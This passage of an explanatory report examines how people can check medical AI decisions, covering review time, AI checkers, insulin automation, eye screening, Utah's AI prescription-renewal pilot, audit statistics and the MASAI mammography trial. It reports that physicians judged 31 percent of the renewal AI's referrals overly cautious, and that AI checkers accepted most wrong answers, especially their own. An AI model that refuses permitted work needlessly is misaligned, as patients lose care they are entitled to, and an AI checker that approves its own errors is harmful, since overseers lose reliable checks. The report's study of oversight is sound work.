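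Links from an AI summary to its sources help a reviewer check the statements in the summary, but not find what the AI left out. Suppose a summary of a 300-page chart contains 30 statements, each linked to its source. At ten seconds per statement, checking them all takes five minutes. Searching the chart for an omitted fact, at a page a minute, takes five hours. Omissions can be the more dangerous errors. When Wu and colleagues tested AI advice on specialist questions, more than 80 percent of the potentially severe errors were failures to recommend something the AI should have. Recommendations differ from summaries, but omissions are hard to catch in both because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page.

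An AI can make parts of a treatment recommendation checkable by quoting the guideline and listing the patient's test results. The reviewer can then check that the guideline covers such patients. The reviewer should also check the guideline's date, because Bergamaschi and colleagues found that AI models given an outdated guideline followed current advice less often than models given none. Even a current guideline rests on average results, so the counterfactual for this patient remains unknown.

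Unhelpful explanations can do harm. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with an AI's diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that lists what the task requires and what the agent has assumed. It hardly improved accuracy, though participants found errors faster with it (g = −0.65 for time). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). A hospital that measured only review time would have judged the display a success. The study had only 12 participants.

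### How long checking takes

Few researchers have timed pure review, in which a clinician only approves or corrects an AI's decision, and most have timed the whole case instead. In Goh's first trial, doctors averaged 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The difference could be due to chance. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors took 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 when the doctors went first. Wang and colleagues pooled three studies and found that using AI added 0.4 minutes on average, but the true effect could range from saving four minutes to adding five.

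Doctors who think through a case with an AI take about as long as doctors who work alone. At 631 seconds per case, 1,000 decisions a day would require about 175 hours of work, or 22 doctors on eight-hour shifts. A hospital that wants such careful review of every decision will save little or no staff time by using the AI.

Reviewing can be quicker when the AI does a separate part of the job. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), an AI interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. It gave no medical advice during the interview, but afterwards wrote a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, which a doctor could edit before anything reached the patient. Reviewing took these doctors less time than whole consultations had taken doctors in earlier studies. Their final decisions were also better when they reviewed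 the AI's notes than when they reviewed notes by nurse practitioners, physician assistants or less experienced doctors. That comparison reflects the quality of the AI's notes and doesn't show how many of its errors the doctors caught.

When reviewers have less time, they must choose what to examine. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline answers or the AI's known weaknesses. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it requires knowing the weaknesses beforehand, and when outcomes are delayed, nobody may know them yet.

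### Whether a second AI can do the checking

An AI checker costs little and doesn't get tired, but it is useful only if it can detect the first AI's errors. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models that answer questions about medical images. After each model answered a question, a fresh copy of the same model judged whether the answer was right. On average, the copies accepted 71.0 percent of the wrong answers.

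The models were especially likely to accept their own mistakes. After adjusting for how strict each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, Jin and colleagues found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the checker had produced it. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again helped little, because in 79.0 percent of these cases it repeated the error or gave a compatible answer. After the models revised their answers over five rounds of such feedback, at most 5.9 percent of the initially wrong answers were correct in any of the five datasets.

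Their remedy resembles Fok and Weld's maze. Suppose a model reports a mass in the left lung. A copy of the model that hasn't seen this answer gives a rival one, say the right lung. The procedure then turns the disagreement into a narrow question about which side the mass is on. Another copy, which has seen neither answer, responds from the image alone, and the original answer stands only if this observation supports it. The method lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that hides the original answer.

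The check is an improvement, but it may not be enough for an AI that is already accurate. In an early test, it caught 23.9 percent of wrongly accepted answers but also withdrew 12.1 percent of correctly accepted ones. If the same rates applied to an AI that is wrong in 200 of 10,000 cases, the check would flag about 48 errors along with 1,186 correct answers, and miss 152 errors. A doctor who examined only the flagged cases would find about one error in every 26, compared with one in 50 in a random sample. The study used small, openly available models, so the strongest current models may well do better.

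Checkers do better when they have information that the first AI lacked. Bergamaschi and colleagues used an AI to grade treatment plans against criteria from the relevant guideline, and it gave the same grade as physicians for 89.0 percent of 200 plans. This figure is somewhat inflated because they had adjusted the grader's instructions using the same plans. Physicians also put only one plan in the most dangerous category, so the test gives little evidence of whether the grader recognises dangerous advice.

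For the same reason, a second AI may be most useful for summaries. It can compare a summary with all 300 pages of a chart, which no busy doctor will do, and list possible omissions with a link to each page. A doctor can check each suggestion in seconds. The hospital would still have to pay people to read some of the charts in full to find out how many omissions the second AI misses.

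## Decisions that can be checked quickly or cheaply: insulin dosing, eye screening and prescription renewal

Software already adjusts insulin doses and screens eyes for diabetic damage without a clinician approving each decision, and Utah is testing whether an AI can renew prescriptions in the same way. People can check the software's work fairly soon in all three cases. A sensor measures glucose after each insulin dose, an expert can reread an eye photograph, and a pharmacist can compare a renewal with prescribing rules and the patient's record. The pharmacist's check depends on how complete and accurate that record is, and Utah does not require the AI to have the record.

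### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages blood vessels over many years, while too much can cause seizures or death within hours. In an automated insulin delivery system, a program uses readings from a glucose sensor to set how much insulin a pump gives.

Control-IQ, a program made by Tandem Diabetes Care, recalculates insulin delivery about every five minutes, when a new glucose reading arrives. The readings come from a sensor that estimates glucose in the fluid under the skin. The program forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead from recent readings and the insulin still active in the body. With the standard settings, it does not change the background supply of insulin if the forecast is between about 112 and 160 milligrams per decilitre. It increases the supply above that range, reduces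 it below, and stops it if the forecast falls under 70. If the forecast exceeds 180, it can add a correction dose.

The loop corrects many of its own mistakes. If the pump has given slightly too much insulin, glucose falls faster than forecast and the program reduces delivery. But it cannot remove insulin that is already in the body, and a dose keeps working for hours. The designers therefore kept the automatic steps small. Control-IQ gives at most one correction dose an hour, and only 60 percent of the amount it calculates. If the sensor signal drops out for 20 minutes, the pump returns to a background rate that the user and clinician chose. An alarm warns of low glucose, and the user can eat sugar or switch the automation off.

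In a six-month trial published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to the automated system or to a sensor and pump without automation. The main measure was time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It rose from 61 to 71 percent with automation and stayed at 59 percent without it. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody had a severe episode of low glucose, but one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids, after the pump failed to deliver insulin. In 2025, Yogish Kudva and colleagues reported a similar benefit in 319 people with type 2 diabetes, whose time in range rose from 48 to 64 percent with automation and from 51 to 52 percent without it.

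The sensor that guides the doses also measures time in range, which weakens this evidence. If it reads too high, the program gives too much insulin while the patient appears to be safely in range. A finger-prick test can independently check a single reading. For the whole trial, the check was HbA1c, a laboratory measure of average glucose over two or three months. It improved by 0.33 percentage points more with automation, so the benefit was not just a sensor error.

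Even an accurate glucose reading is a proxy for complications that are years away. Developers can rely on this proxy because a large trial that ended in 1993 found that intensive insulin treatment cut the risk of developing diabetic eye disease by 76 percent over an average of six and a half years.

Shao, Scheideman and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, attribute the growing use of these systems mainly to better glucose control and accumulating evidence from daily life, not to greater trust. It probably also helped that automation replaced the patient's arithmetic rather than a clinician's review. Patients had worked out their own insulin doses several times a day, without a doctor approving each one, and nobody did this while the patient slept.

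The case for autonomy could weaken as insulin dosing systems take on more tasks. Shao and colleagues expect AI to manage many of these systems soon. They also describe fully automated systems, now in development, that would not need the user to announce meals. A meal dose is much larger than a routine adjustment to the background supply, so a system that mistakes a sensor error for a meal could do more harm before the next few readings revealed the mistake. A program that keeps learning may also come to behave differently from the version researchers tested. The sensor would still reveal most bad doses the same day, but the trial results would no longer predict how often they occur.

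### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can also damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can often prevent serious sight loss if they find this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in time. Guidelines therefore recommend regular eye examinations, but many patients don't get them.

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the first device that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Clinic staff photograph both eyes. If the photographs are good enough, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

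The authorisation was based on a trial that Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published later that year. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The software had to detect retinopathy that was more than mild, or swelling in the centre of the retina. Specially certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs and scans of the retina's layers, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them to provide the reference standard.

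Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had the disease, and the software detected 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the 621 patients without the disease. After adjusting for having recruited extra patients at high risk, the researchers reported a sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the software detected) of 87.2 percent and a specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it cleared) of 90.7 percent. They had set minimums of 85 and 82.5 percent in advance.

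An expert can see the damage on the day of the photograph, so the trial didn't have to wait for anyone to lose their sight. After installing the software, a clinic can check it the same way by sending a random sample of "normal" results to an expert. Suppose 10 percent of the clinic's patients have the disease. At the trial's accuracy, the software would clear about 829 of every 1,000 patients, including 13 with the disease. A sample of 250 cleared patients would contain about four missed cases, and the clinic could learn of them within days. If the expert found 15, the clinic would have good reason to stop using the software.

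An expert who rereads the same photograph can check whether the software interpreted it correctly, but cannot find damage outside the frame. The Wisconsin graders had wider photographs and additional scans, so the trial also tested whether the clinic's simpler photographs contained enough information.

Later studies show that a good result for one program is little evidence that another will perform well. In 2021, Aaron Lee and colleagues tested seven screening programs from five companies on photographs from 23,724 American veterans and found sensitivities ranging from 51 to 86 percent. Shao and colleagues add that programs trained mainly on white patients perform worse in more diverse populations. But when Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) tested a Google system on 7,651 patients in Thai primary care, its sensitivity was 91 percent, compared with 85 percent for the retina specialists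 who reviewed the photographs, and specificity was about equal. Researchers could discover both the failures and the successes quickly because they could compare the programs' results with expert readings.

AI eye screening can also increase the number of patients who are examined. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye examination during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group had the examination, but only 22 percent of the second group had one within six months. Software that examines everyone and detects 87 percent of cases would find more disease than a specialist who detects every case but sees only half the patients.

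Few clinics seem to have taken advantage of this. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 claims for AI retinopathy screening in a large US insurance database up to June 2023, although about 38 million Americans have diabetes. Penultimate (2026), an investor's newsletter, repeats an ophthalmologist's remark that the devices are rarely used, which is hearsay but fits the claims data. The FDA has authorised competing products since 2018, so lack of authorisation is not the main obstacle.

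### Prescription renewal in Utah

Utah's experiment with prescription renewal is newer and more contentious. The state runs a regulatory sandbox, a programme that waives certain rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew Utah residents' prescriptions under this programme. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a renewal costs the patient $4.

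The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists about 190 drugs whose prescriptions the AI can renew. They include treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma, depression and high cholesterol, as well as contraceptives and drugs that prevent blood clots. The agreement excludes controlled substances and injections. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug or change a dose.

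The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the label with Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions. The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it works, what side effects they have noticed, what else they take, and whether they have had any blood tests the drug requires. If everything fits the guidelines, the software renews the prescription.

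The AI must pass a case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer dose or schedule, if information conflicts, or if the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point.

Under the agreement, physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic describes the limits of 250 and 1,000 patients as applying to each group of medicines, which would mean far more review than the agreement's wording suggests.

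Utah has been slow to relax this review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch. Physicians approved the renewals the AI proposed during those months, so the results don't show what happens without a physician's check beforehand.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. Physicians considered 31 percent of the referrals overly cautious.

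Doctronic has publicised a higher figure of 97 percent agreement, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first physician or a second one approved it. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. A fairer test would also send some approved renewals to a second physician, who might question a few of them. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started its own review with ten volunteer clinicians.

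Later figures are harder to interpret. Nonalgorithmic cites data that journalists obtained from the state, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. That is about a quarter, compared with the 72 percent it had recommended for renewal, so the two figures probably measure different things. Two physicians both disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. Doctronic reports no adverse events. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefit.

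### The dispute over what a renewal involves

The AMA objected as soon as the pilot became public. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk, because medicine depends on "judgment, context, and accountability". Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's commerce department, replied that the state wanted to learn where AI could be used responsibly in low-risk interactions to cut costs and improve access.

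In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions at every refill, and check whether the drug still works. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, a family physician, said that in his own view a drug that once suited a patient may no longer do so. Public Citizen (2026) also disputes that renewals are low-risk, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

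The state refused, and officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May, gives a better answer by comparing the AI with how renewals happen now. Covering doctors often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs from the pharmacy's own records. Patients who run out of medicine may stop taking it, and the memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year.

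The memorandum also acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist meets the patient and may remember them, and recent test results matter most in long-term illness. Drug Topics (2026) gives the example of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure before renewing the prescription, but Doctronic's AI cannot.

### Checking a renewal without waiting for harm

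The harm from a wrong prescription renewal may come late. Someone who takes too much levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, may lose bone for years before a fracture. But a pharmacist can tell that the dose is too high from a recent blood test, which takes a minute to look up. The record can also show that a drug interacts with a new prescription, or that a hospital doctor stopped it last month. In each case the evidence already exists on the day of the renewal, so anyone with the full record can check it quickly.

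Doctronic's AI doesn't necessarily have all the medical information relevant to a prescription renewal. Surescripts shows what pharmacies dispensed, but not kidney function, blood pressure, new diagnoses or a doctor's reasons for stopping a drug. The AI asks patients about their blood tests, but a patient may remember having a test without knowing the result. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, note that public documents do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. They add that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

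The memorandum understates this problem when it says that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list includes levothyroxine, which needs such monitoring, and the memorandum itself proposes laboratory tests before the AI renews chlorthalidone (a diuretic) and before patients continue taking certain drugs that prevent clots. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and adding questions about bleeding. These changes are sensible, but they show that the original list was too broad for an AI without test results.

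Utah considered requiring the patient's full record, or a free video visit if the record was unavailable, before any renewal. It decided against this, partly because about 22 percent of the state's adults have no primary care provider and the requirement might exclude the people who need the service most. Instead, the AI should encourage patients to share their records and note their reasons if they decline.

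The state could use the records more cheaply by leaving the service open to everyone and obtaining full records for only a random sample of renewals, with the patients' permission. A pharmacist would check whether information the AI lacked would have changed the decision. Doctronic's physicians have mostly judged renewals on the information the AI gathered, so their agreement with it doesn't show how often it lacked something important. The check wouldn't cover patients without any records, but the state could partly make up for this by offering some of them a blood test.

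### What 250 clean cases can prove

In the earlier licensing example, a board needed about 3,000 clean cases to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000. The same method gives an upper bound for an audit of any size. If physicians check n randomly chosen renewals and find no serious errors, the highest error rate p that remains plausible, by the usual 95 percent standard, is the one that would produce such a clean result 5 percent of the time:

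(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 250 clean cases, the upper bound is 3/250, or 1.2 percent.

| Cases checked, with no serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 6,000 |
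| 250 (Utah's first phase) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (first and second phases together) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

A perfect score in the first phase would not rule out a rate of 1,200 serious errors per 100,000 renewals, though the true rate may be far lower. At that point, the agreement would let the AI issue prescriptions before a physician sees them.

It also matters whether Utah counts 250 patients in total or in each group of medicines. If only ten of the first 250 patients take drugs that prevent clots, ten cases without a serious error are compatible with a serious error rate of up to about 26 percent in that group. (The rule of three gives 30 percent, because it is less accurate for small samples.) A wrong renewal of one of these drugs can cause a fatal bleed, so a low error rate across all patients would not be enough to show that these renewals are safe. If Utah checked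 250 patients in each group and found no serious errors, the upper bound would be 1.2 percent for every group.

The rule assumes that the physicians recognise every serious error they see. If they recognise only a share d, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(d × n).

If the audit detects half of all errors (d = 0.5), 250 clean cases are still consistent with an error rate as high as 2.4 percent. For errors that only a missing blood test would reveal, d may be close to zero, and then even a large number of clean cases would be weak evidence that such errors are rare. Adding test results to the audit could therefore improve it more than doubling the number of cases.

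In the third phase, the number of cases checked depends on how many renewals the AI completes. At the pace Nonalgorithmic reports, that is at most about 800 a year. A 5 to 10 percent sample would contain 40 to 80 renewals, and finding no serious errors in a year would put an upper bound of about 4 to 7.5 percent on the rate of serious errors. This is weaker evidence than the first phase provides. With 100,000 renewals a year, the same sampling percentages would give a bound of 0.06 percent or lower. A small service should therefore check a fixed number of cases, even if that means checking nearly all of them.

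The rule of three applies only when an audit finds no errors. If the 13 disputed renewals came from 600 that physicians reviewed, the dispute rate would be about 2.2 percent, with an upper bound of about 3.4 percent. Not every disputed renewal would have harmed someone, and nobody has published a comparable figure for Utah's doctors. The state could get one by mixing ordinary doctors' renewals into the audit without telling the reviewers which were which.

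The count should also start again when the software changes substantially. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many of its referrals overly cautious. The earlier version would have referred those extra cases to a physician, so its clean record would provide no evidence about them. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget, warns that vendors may be able to change an accepted system significantly without the scrutiny it received at first.

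Utah is already trying the approach on other decisions. A second company, Legion, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires its AI to refer anyone who is pregnant or shows signs of suicidality or mania. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) describes another pilot, in which an AI selects acne treatments from a fixed list of creams and other topical drugs. Acne is visible, so a dermatologist could check a sample of the AI's choices from photographs. But worsening depression may be apparent only to someone who asks the right questions, and a patient who wants the renewal quickly may not answer them fully.

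## Decisions whose results take years: cancer screening and chronic disease

Radiologists check screening mammograms for breast cancer in women without symptoms, and they clear nearly all of the women. If a radiologist or an AI wrongly clears a mammogram, nothing reveals the mistake at first, because the woman feels well and may not have another mammogram for two years. A hospital that can't wait that long needs an early measure of how well an AI performs, such as the number of cancers it helps to find. The performance of AI that treats high blood pressure or diabetes is also hard to judge early, because treatment is largely meant to prevent strokes, blindness and deaths that may be many years away.

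### Interval cancers

An interval cancer is a breast cancer found after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, often because the woman notices a lump. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that these cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. Their rate is therefore an important sign of how well a screening programme works.

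A single interval cancer is only weak evidence that somebody misread a mammogram. Researchers who reviewed the earlier images found highly suspicious signs in about 20 to 30 percent of cases. Other tumours were too faint to recognise or grew quickly after the screening. Some misreadings also never lead to an interval cancer, because a slow-growing tumour may cause no symptoms before the next round finds it. The rate of interval cancers is more useful for comparing large groups of women, since fast-growing tumours should be about equally common in each.

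### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. With AI, a program called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7 percent of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists looked at after reading the image themselves.

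The AI decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram, but never cleared one by itself. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for more tests, and they often disagreed with the AI. Their instructions were to recall the 1 percent of women it rated highest-risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 percent of them.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Almost five years after the first woman entered the trial, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers.

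| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | about 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | about 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

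The AI reduced the number of readings by 44.2 percent. The researchers did not time the radiologists, but if radiologists read 50 mammograms an hour, as Lång and colleagues assumed, the reduction would save about 970 hours. Screening with AI also found 29 percent more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms.

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if it led to at most 20 percent more interval cancers than standard screening. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore met its goal but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

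The trial met its goal partly because the AI group happened to have fewer of these cancers. If each group had had 88, the same calculation could not have ruled out an increase of up to 34 percent with AI, and the trial would have missed its goal despite identical rates.

The radiologists may also have come to trust the AI more as the trial went on. Among the first 80,000 women, screening with AI found 20 percent more cancers, compared with 29 percent more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that follow-up tests on recalled women, which often confirmed the AI's warnings, may have reinforced this trust. But those tests provide feedback only on women whom radiologists recalled, so over a few months a radiologist could learn that the AI's high scores deserve attention without learning whether it is safe to rely on its low scores.

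### When finding more cancers does harm

Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit. Overdiagnosis occurs when screening finds a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or shortened the woman's life. She may have surgery or radiotherapy for it without any benefit. The risk is greatest with low-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so.

In MASAI, radiologists found 68 in situ cancers with AI and 45 without. Hernström and colleagues note that the lowest-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts did not increase, and that 12 of the additional in situ cancers were of the highest grade and so likely to become invasive. This is reassuring, but 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I cancers, which usually grow slowly. Some of these women may have benefited from early treatment, and others may never have needed it.

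Nobody can tell which women were overdiagnosed, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, no one can learn what it would have done if left alone. Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis only for a group. Because MASAI assigned women at random, roughly the same number in each group should have had a growing cancer. If the AI only helps radiologists find cancers earlier, the other group should gradually catch up as the remaining tumours cause symptoms or appear at later screenings. An excess that persists for many years suggests overdiagnosis. Doctors had diagnosed about 420 women in the AI group and 355 in the other, counting both screening and interval cancers, a difference of 65. If later rounds reduced the difference to 15, that would be the estimated number of overdiagnosed women. The estimate becomes harder to make if women in both groups later have screening with AI.

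Overdiagnosis also distorts sensitivity, a measure that regulators and hospitals commonly use to judge screening software. The trial's researchers calculated it as

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers),

which gives 338/420, or 80.5 percent, with AI and 262/355, or 73.8 percent, without. If the AI had not reduced interval cancers at all, sensitivity would still have risen to 338/431, or 78.4 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the additional cancers found at screening, and the formula counts every overdiagnosed cancer among them as a success. A hospital that gave an AI more autonomy for raising sensitivity could be rewarding it for unnecessary treatment.

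### Letting AI clear mammograms by itself

MASAI's early results suggest how much the remaining radiologist adds when the AI gives a mammogram a low risk score. Among the first 40,000 women screened with AI, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7. Radiologists read all these mammograms and found six cancers. At 50 mammograms an hour, that is about 100 hours of reading for each cancer. They also recalled 253 women in this group who did not have cancer, although some of them had reported symptoms, which software that reads only images would miss.

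A careful reader might have found more than six, because the radiologists in this count could see the AI's score. The researchers wanted the score to make radiologists less inclined to recall low-risk women, but it probably also made some of them look less closely.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spanish trial in which AI classified low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. The trial applied both this strategy and standard double reading to the images of all 31,301 women. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent and increased detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. However, it increased recalls by 14.8 percent, which exceeded the limit set for the trial.

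OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI classified 19,917 examinations as normal by itself, including 11 from women whose cancers the standard readers found. But across the whole trial, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed and missed 24 that standard reading found. It found 35 percent more in situ cancers than standard reading but only 10.1 percent more invasive ones, so the 54 may have been less dangerous on average than the 24.

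No woman in this trial depended on the AI alone, because radiologists read every image under the standard strategy. This protected the participants but made it impossible to compare interval cancers. When standard readers found a cancer on an image that the AI had cleared, doctors could treat it, so nobody will learn whether it would have caused symptoms before the next screening.

A hospital could have the AI clear fewer mammograms. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of ways to use AI in screening programmes, includes a simulation in which the software cleared only mammograms with scores of 3 or lower. But in MASAI's early data, radiologists found cancer at similar rates in women with scores of 1 to 3 (three cancers among 16,996 women) and women with scores of 4 to 7 (three among 13,468). A lower threshold would therefore give radiologists more mammograms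 to read without making clearance much safer for each woman, although six cancers are too few to be confident about this.

The larger trials now under way keep a person involved. England launched one in November 2026 that will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). A human expert will read every image, according to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes a study in which one radiologist will still read the lower-risk images. Tundra Space's *Artificial Intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* lists 150,000 participants and a completion date of June 2033.

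*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, concluded that nobody had produced the evidence needed to support replacing radiologists with AI. The MASAI trial has since reported the first interval-cancer result, but a radiologist read every image in the system it tested. Where two radiologists are available for each mammogram, replacing one of them with AI now has good support. Letting AI clear low-risk images alone is a larger step, but it may still be reasonable where radiologists are scarce, because the 100 hours they would spend finding one cancer among those images might help more women elsewhere. The programme would have to accept missing a known number of cancers, without evidence of how dangerous those cancers are.

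### How many women a trial needs

To find out whether AI-only clearance causes more interval cancers, researchers would have to randomly assign women to it and wait. Interval cancers are rare, so the trial would need to be very large. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates in the two groups. The number of women needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

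The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose that standard screening leads to 2.0 interval cancers per 1,000 women and AI-only clearance would raise this to 2.5. Then

n = 7.84 × (0.001996 + 0.002494) / 0.0005² ≈ 141,000.

The trial would need about 282,000 women in all. At MASAI's enrollment rate, recruiting them would take about four and a half years. The last women to join would then need two years of follow-up, and the cancer registry would need some months to record their diagnoses.

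Halving the difference a trial must detect roughly quadruples the number of women it needs. To confirm a difference as small as the one in MASAI, 1.55 versus 1.76 per 1,000, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group. If England's trial divides its participants equally among its three groups, each will have about 230,000, which is enough for the example above but not for a difference as small as MASAI's.

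Researchers can avoid some of the wait by testing software on old mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of a Google system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The system flagged 25 percent of the interval cancers, and detection rose by 17.7 percent in a simulation where it replaced the second reader. But when the researchers ran the system on new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to adjust the threshold for flagging a mammogram because the new images differed from the old ones.

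MASAI's researchers are also storing their images so that they can test newer software against the trial's outcomes, but those outcomes can't settle every disagreement. If a new program flags a mammogram that radiologists cleared, and the woman wasn't diagnosed with cancer in the following years, the program may have raised a false alarm or found a tumour that was still undiagnosed.

### AI Consult in Kenya

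In primary care, a measure available the same day can still be a poor guide to patients' health. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Its AI Consult system runs in the background of the electronic record, checks the officer's notes at several points in a visit, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must look at a red warning before continuing but can reject the advice.

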